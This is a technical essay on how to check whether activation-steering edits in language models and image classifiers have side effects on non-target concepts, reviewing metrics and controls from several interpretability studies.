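In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into two scores for edits to facts about cities, people and other entities. They run a language model on "Tokyo is a large city", take the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the continent, and copy it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from Europe to Asia. If they make the same edit while the model reads "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be French.

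- **Cause** is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the second entity's value.
- **Isolate** is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer keeps the first entity's value, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two. The table gives percentage results for Llama2-7B on held-out entities and prompt wordings.

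| How the method finds the part to copy | New entities | New wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe, trained adversarially | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS learns from the edited model's outputs, so its advantage over a probe on a test of outputs is unsurprising. The probe's scores are also worse than they look. The overall score is an ordinary average rather than the harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues use, so an edit that does nothing scores 50% if the model answers every prompt correctly.

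The Isolate score has the problem described above, because it treats every change in another attribute as an error. Suppose an edit makes the model place Paris in Japan, and the model also changes the continent, language and time zone to match. Of the five non-target attributes for cities, only latitude and longitude stay the same, so Isolate is 0.4 and the overall score is at most 0.7. An edit that changes only the country, so that the model places Paris in both Japan and Europe, could score a perfect 1.

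Huang and colleagues found that none of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language. The methods may have failed, or the model may be inferring the language from the new country. Scoring the language prompts against Japanese instead of French could distinguish these explanations. The methods also failed to separate latitude from longitude, where a failure of the methods is more likely because neither coordinate determines the other.

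### Giving a side effect the chance to appear

A behavioural check can detect a side effect on a concept only if the output it measures depends on that concept. A restaurant's star rating depends on food, service and other things, so a change in the rating doesn't show which of them an edit disturbed. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) measures each concept separately by adding a few words, such as "The food was", to the end of a review and having a language model continue with a positive or negative adjective. One can then test whether an edit to service also affects food by comparing the probabilities of those adjectives before and after the edit.

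The prompts matter as much as the outputs. If every test prompt were a simple sum, the check would miss an edit that made the model less willing to admit uncertainty. Ong and colleagues therefore measured their matrix of side effects on several types of prompt.

Some side effects fall outside any list of concepts, and the model's predictions on unrelated text provide a rough measure of those. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over a set N of neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

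K = (1/|N|) Σₓ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x))

Here p₀ and p_T are the probabilities of each possible next word without and with the edit. Suppose only two words are possible, and an edit changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037 nats

The divergence is never negative, so a change on one sentence can't cancel a change on another. But K doesn't show what changed, and neutral sentences may never mention the concepts that matter. Two edits with equal K may also disrupt a particular task to different degrees, according to the paper.

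K is most useful for making comparisons fair. Researchers often compare an edit with a random direction of the same length, to rule out that any push of that size would have the same effect. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random push may hardly affect the output, which would make it an easy control to beat. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also compares its edits with random directions scaled to the same K, which is a harder test.

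Testing a single strength is risky too. A weak edit may seem specific because it has hardly changed anything, and a very strong one may reduce the text to gibberish, which affects every score. Ong and colleagues measured their slopes only over strengths that did not degrade the text. A slope is a good summary if side effects grow steadily, but it can hide an abrupt change at the strongest setting, so the score at each strength is also worth reporting.

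### A broad suite for general damage

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, a suite of eight evaluators that produces eleven side-effect scores. A language model judges whether each response is fluent and relevant to the instruction. The other scores come from benchmarks of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, and the handling of harmful and harmless requests.

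The side effect on each score is the unsteered model's result minus the steered model's, divided by the score's range, with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the average across the eleven scores. A composite of 0.10 means that the scores worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

The evaluation covered 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma-2, with up to 500 concepts per method and a range of strengths for methods with adjustable strength. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. One of the most effective methods raised the expression of the intended concept by 1.20 and 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation-editing method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without larger side effects.

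Such a suite can reveal general damage, but it would miss many specific side effects. For example, an edit meant to change how a model rates the service could also reverse how it rates the food, without affecting its performance in mathematics. The suite therefore cannot replace tests of particular non-target concepts.

### A real edit or a bias towards one label?

An edit can produce the right answers by making the model favour one answer regardless of the question. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) devised a test for this, called Cross-Rule Transfer, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.2-1B whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob".

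The model always answered that the statement followed, so it was right on nearly all the items of the first type and wrong on every contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between the average activations on successes and failures. When they applied it only to the contradictions, accuracy rose to 100%, and there were no side effects because they hadn't edited anything else.

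Applying the vector to 500 items of a type the model already handled well reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, with the model wrongly labelling 298 items as contradictions. This test caught the errors because its items had the same possible answers as the items the edit was meant to fix. A general-knowledge test would have missed them because "contradiction" is never a possible answer there.

Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with an explicit bias, which added 3 to the favoured label's score just before the model chose its answer. The two interventions had identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks. Applying the vector only at the final label fixed all the contradictions, while applying it only during the preceding reasoning fixed none. Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers. These results are strong evidence that the vector changed the choice of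 label without improving the reasoning.

According to the paper's text, no edit strength fixed the contradictions without ruining the other items. But its table of strengths shows 100% accuracy on the full benchmark at three weaker settings, and accuracy collapses only at the chosen strength and above. These can't both be right, so the collapse is well established only for the chosen strength.

Even perfect accuracy at a weaker setting would not rule out a label bias. Suppose the model's score for "follows" exceeds its score for "contradicts" by 5 when the statement follows and by 1 when it doesn't. Adding 3 to the "contradicts" score then makes every answer right, and adding 6 makes the model always answer "contradicts". Showing that an edit does more than add a label bias requires comparing it with an explicit bias at each strength.

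### Comparing an edit with its competitor

A random vector is also a weak control because an edit may affect a whole family of related concepts, and it will then outperform a random vector even if it has nothing to do with the concept it is named after. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) uses a more demanding control, a vector built in the same way for a competing concept.

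One study steered a model towards two ethical frameworks: Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. For each framework, the researchers compared the model's activations under an instruction to apply it with those under a neutral instruction. They turned the differences into steering vectors in three ways, one of which was to train a logistic probe and use its weights. A language model then scored every steered answer for both frameworks, from 0 to 1.

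The specificity of the Kantian vector is the Kantian score it produces minus the Kantian score that the utilitarian vector produces. The test averages this with the corresponding difference for the utilitarian vector. Here is an invented example:

| Vector added | Change in Kantian score | Change in utilitarian score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kantian | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| Utilitarian | +0.19 | +0.19 |
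| Random | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The specificity is only 0.01 for both vectors because they have almost the same effect. Each still seems to work when compared only with the random vector, which it beats by at least 0.18 on its own framework.

Xu and Sun also avoid the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as good evidence that two edits are alike. With only a few test cases, even a large difference can fail to reach significance. They set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12 beforehand and tested whether the upper confidence bound fell below it. The same approach would suit any claim that an edit does not affect a concept.

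The table gives the results on eight moral situations not used to build the vectors. The first column of numbers is the separation that written definitions of the frameworks achieved, and the second is the highest upper bound for any type and strength of vector. The last is the share of matched pairs of vectors that produced exactly the same answer, for mean-difference vectors at the higher strength.

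| Model | Written instructions | Upper bound for vectors | Identical answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 31% |

All the upper bounds are below 1/12, or 0.083. The two vectors in each pair pointed in nearly the same direction, and most of what they shared seems to have been a request to apply some ethical framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and at a higher strength that pair passed the test in all three models, so steering vectors can pass it.

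In the same experiment, steering with a random direction of the same length as the framework vectors lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian score in every model. Someone who tested only the Kantian vector, and compared it only with unsteered answers, could mistake this uneven drop for a preference for Kantian reasoning.

### When the only output is a class

All these tests rely on asking a language model about the non-target concept. This is not possible with an image classifier that outputs only the species of a bird. If an edit to "wing bars" also disturbs "yellow beak", there is no output for beak colour to check.

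One solution is to find two species that differ only in that concept. Suppose species A and B both have wing bars, but A has a yellow beak and B a black one. Species C and D are the same pair without wing bars. Let t be +1 for wing bars and −1 for none, let c be +1 for a yellow beak and −1 for a black one, and let the classifier's scores be

- A: 2t + 1.5c
- B: 2t − 1.5c
- C: −2t + 1.5c
- D: −2t − 1.5c

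The table starts with a photograph of species A and shows two edits that remove the wing bars. The second also lowers the network's value for the beak from 1 to 0.2.

| Activation | A | B | C | D | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3 |
| Wing bars removed | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Wing bars removed, beak disturbed | −1.7 | −2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

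Both edits change the prediction from A to C, as they should, so checking only the predicted species would miss the side effect. The side effect is visible in the difference between the scores for A and B, which falls from 3 to 0.6. This comparison works even though neither species is the predicted one. If the classifier reports only probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's gives the same difference.

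Real species seldom differ in only one respect, and a classifier may tell A from B partly by the photograph's background. Matched images can test for this. *SUB* (2025) provides 38,400 synthetic images of birds, each with one attribute replaced, covering 768 combinations of species and attribute. If changing the beak changes the difference between the classifier's scores for A and B, and changing other attributes does not, that difference is a good measure of the beak. If the network's treatment of the beak legitimately depends on the wings, images with altered wing bars would also show what change to expect. The image generator may alter other things too, and *SUB* found textures the hardest attributes to replace.

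An X-ray network with a single score for "ill" is even harder to check because there is no pair of classes to compare. Suppose removing edema from the image lowers the score by 1.2, while the activation edit lowers it by 1.9. The extra drop of 0.7 suggests a side effect, but it doesn't show which concept caused it.

### What a good check can still miss

A behavioural check covers only the inputs that someone thought to test. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered language models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models did so more often, and they still answered questions correctly without a supplied text. But they gave wrong answers more often than before when the text was irrelevant or misleading. The first two tests could not have revealed this, because they included no case in which relying on the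 text was a mistake.

A change of language can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues used the smaller Gemma model to compare 13 methods on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages. Relevance fell more in the other languages for 11 of the methods, and fluency fell more for 9. With a difference of means, the intended concept was about equally strong in both settings, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages, on a two-point scale. They also tested a linear probe's weight vector, but its overall benefit was too small to qualify for this comparison.

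Side effects can also cancel out in SteerScope's composite, where an improvement of 0.2 in one score offsets a decline of 0.2 in another. Yang and colleagues found that weak edits sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the edit removed or reversed these gains. The single "ill" score can also hide errors. Suppose an edit removes only part of the edema, which lowers the score by 0.8, and also weakens the evidence for a fracture, which lowers it by another 0.4. The total drop is then 1.2, as expected.

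Averaging the absolute sizes of the changes prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling. However, when a model's words are sampled at random, two unedited runs will also differ, so researchers have to subtract that difference or the edit will look worse than it is.

Language-model judges also make errors. Xu and Sun had a second model score some of the same answers. The two judges' utilitarian scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.68, but their Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34, and the second judge's Kantian scores were 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average. The judges still agreed on which vectors fell below the margin. Checking whether answers are identical requires no judge, because any consistent judge must give identical answers the same score. For concepts with a fixed set of answers, such as "is" or "are", the check can use the model's own probabilities instead of a judge.

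Behavioural checks take a lot of resources, which limits how many can be run. The full SteerScope suite needs about 310 test items for one concept at one strength, and some of them require long answers. Yang and colleagues had the resources to run the more demanding benchmarks on only 50 of their 500 concepts. Matched inputs also take a lot of work if people have to write and label them. Researchers who use probe readings and earlier side effects to decide which tests to run should therefore also test some concepts that neither source flagged.

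### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The table is for cases where the researcher has tested behaviour on suitable prompts at several edit strengths, and has compared the observed change with the expected change rather than with zero.

| Non-target probe reading | Behaviour matches the expected change | Behaviour differs from the expected change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stays the same** | The edit is specific in its behaviour, on inputs like those tested. This rests on the behavioural result, and the reading adds little, or nothing if the edit was orthogonalised against that probe. Other information in the activation may still have changed. | The reading is a false all-clear. Reject or weaken the edit, and do not use this probe to approve similar ones. |
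| **Changes** | The reading may be a false alarm, or the side effect may appear only on other inputs. Test more contexts and higher strengths before dismissing it. The edit may be good enough for the doctor, but not for a researcher who needs the non-target information to be intact. | The edit has a side effect, and the reading may help to identify the concept involved. If a revised edit removes the change in the reading, repeat the behavioural test before accepting it. |
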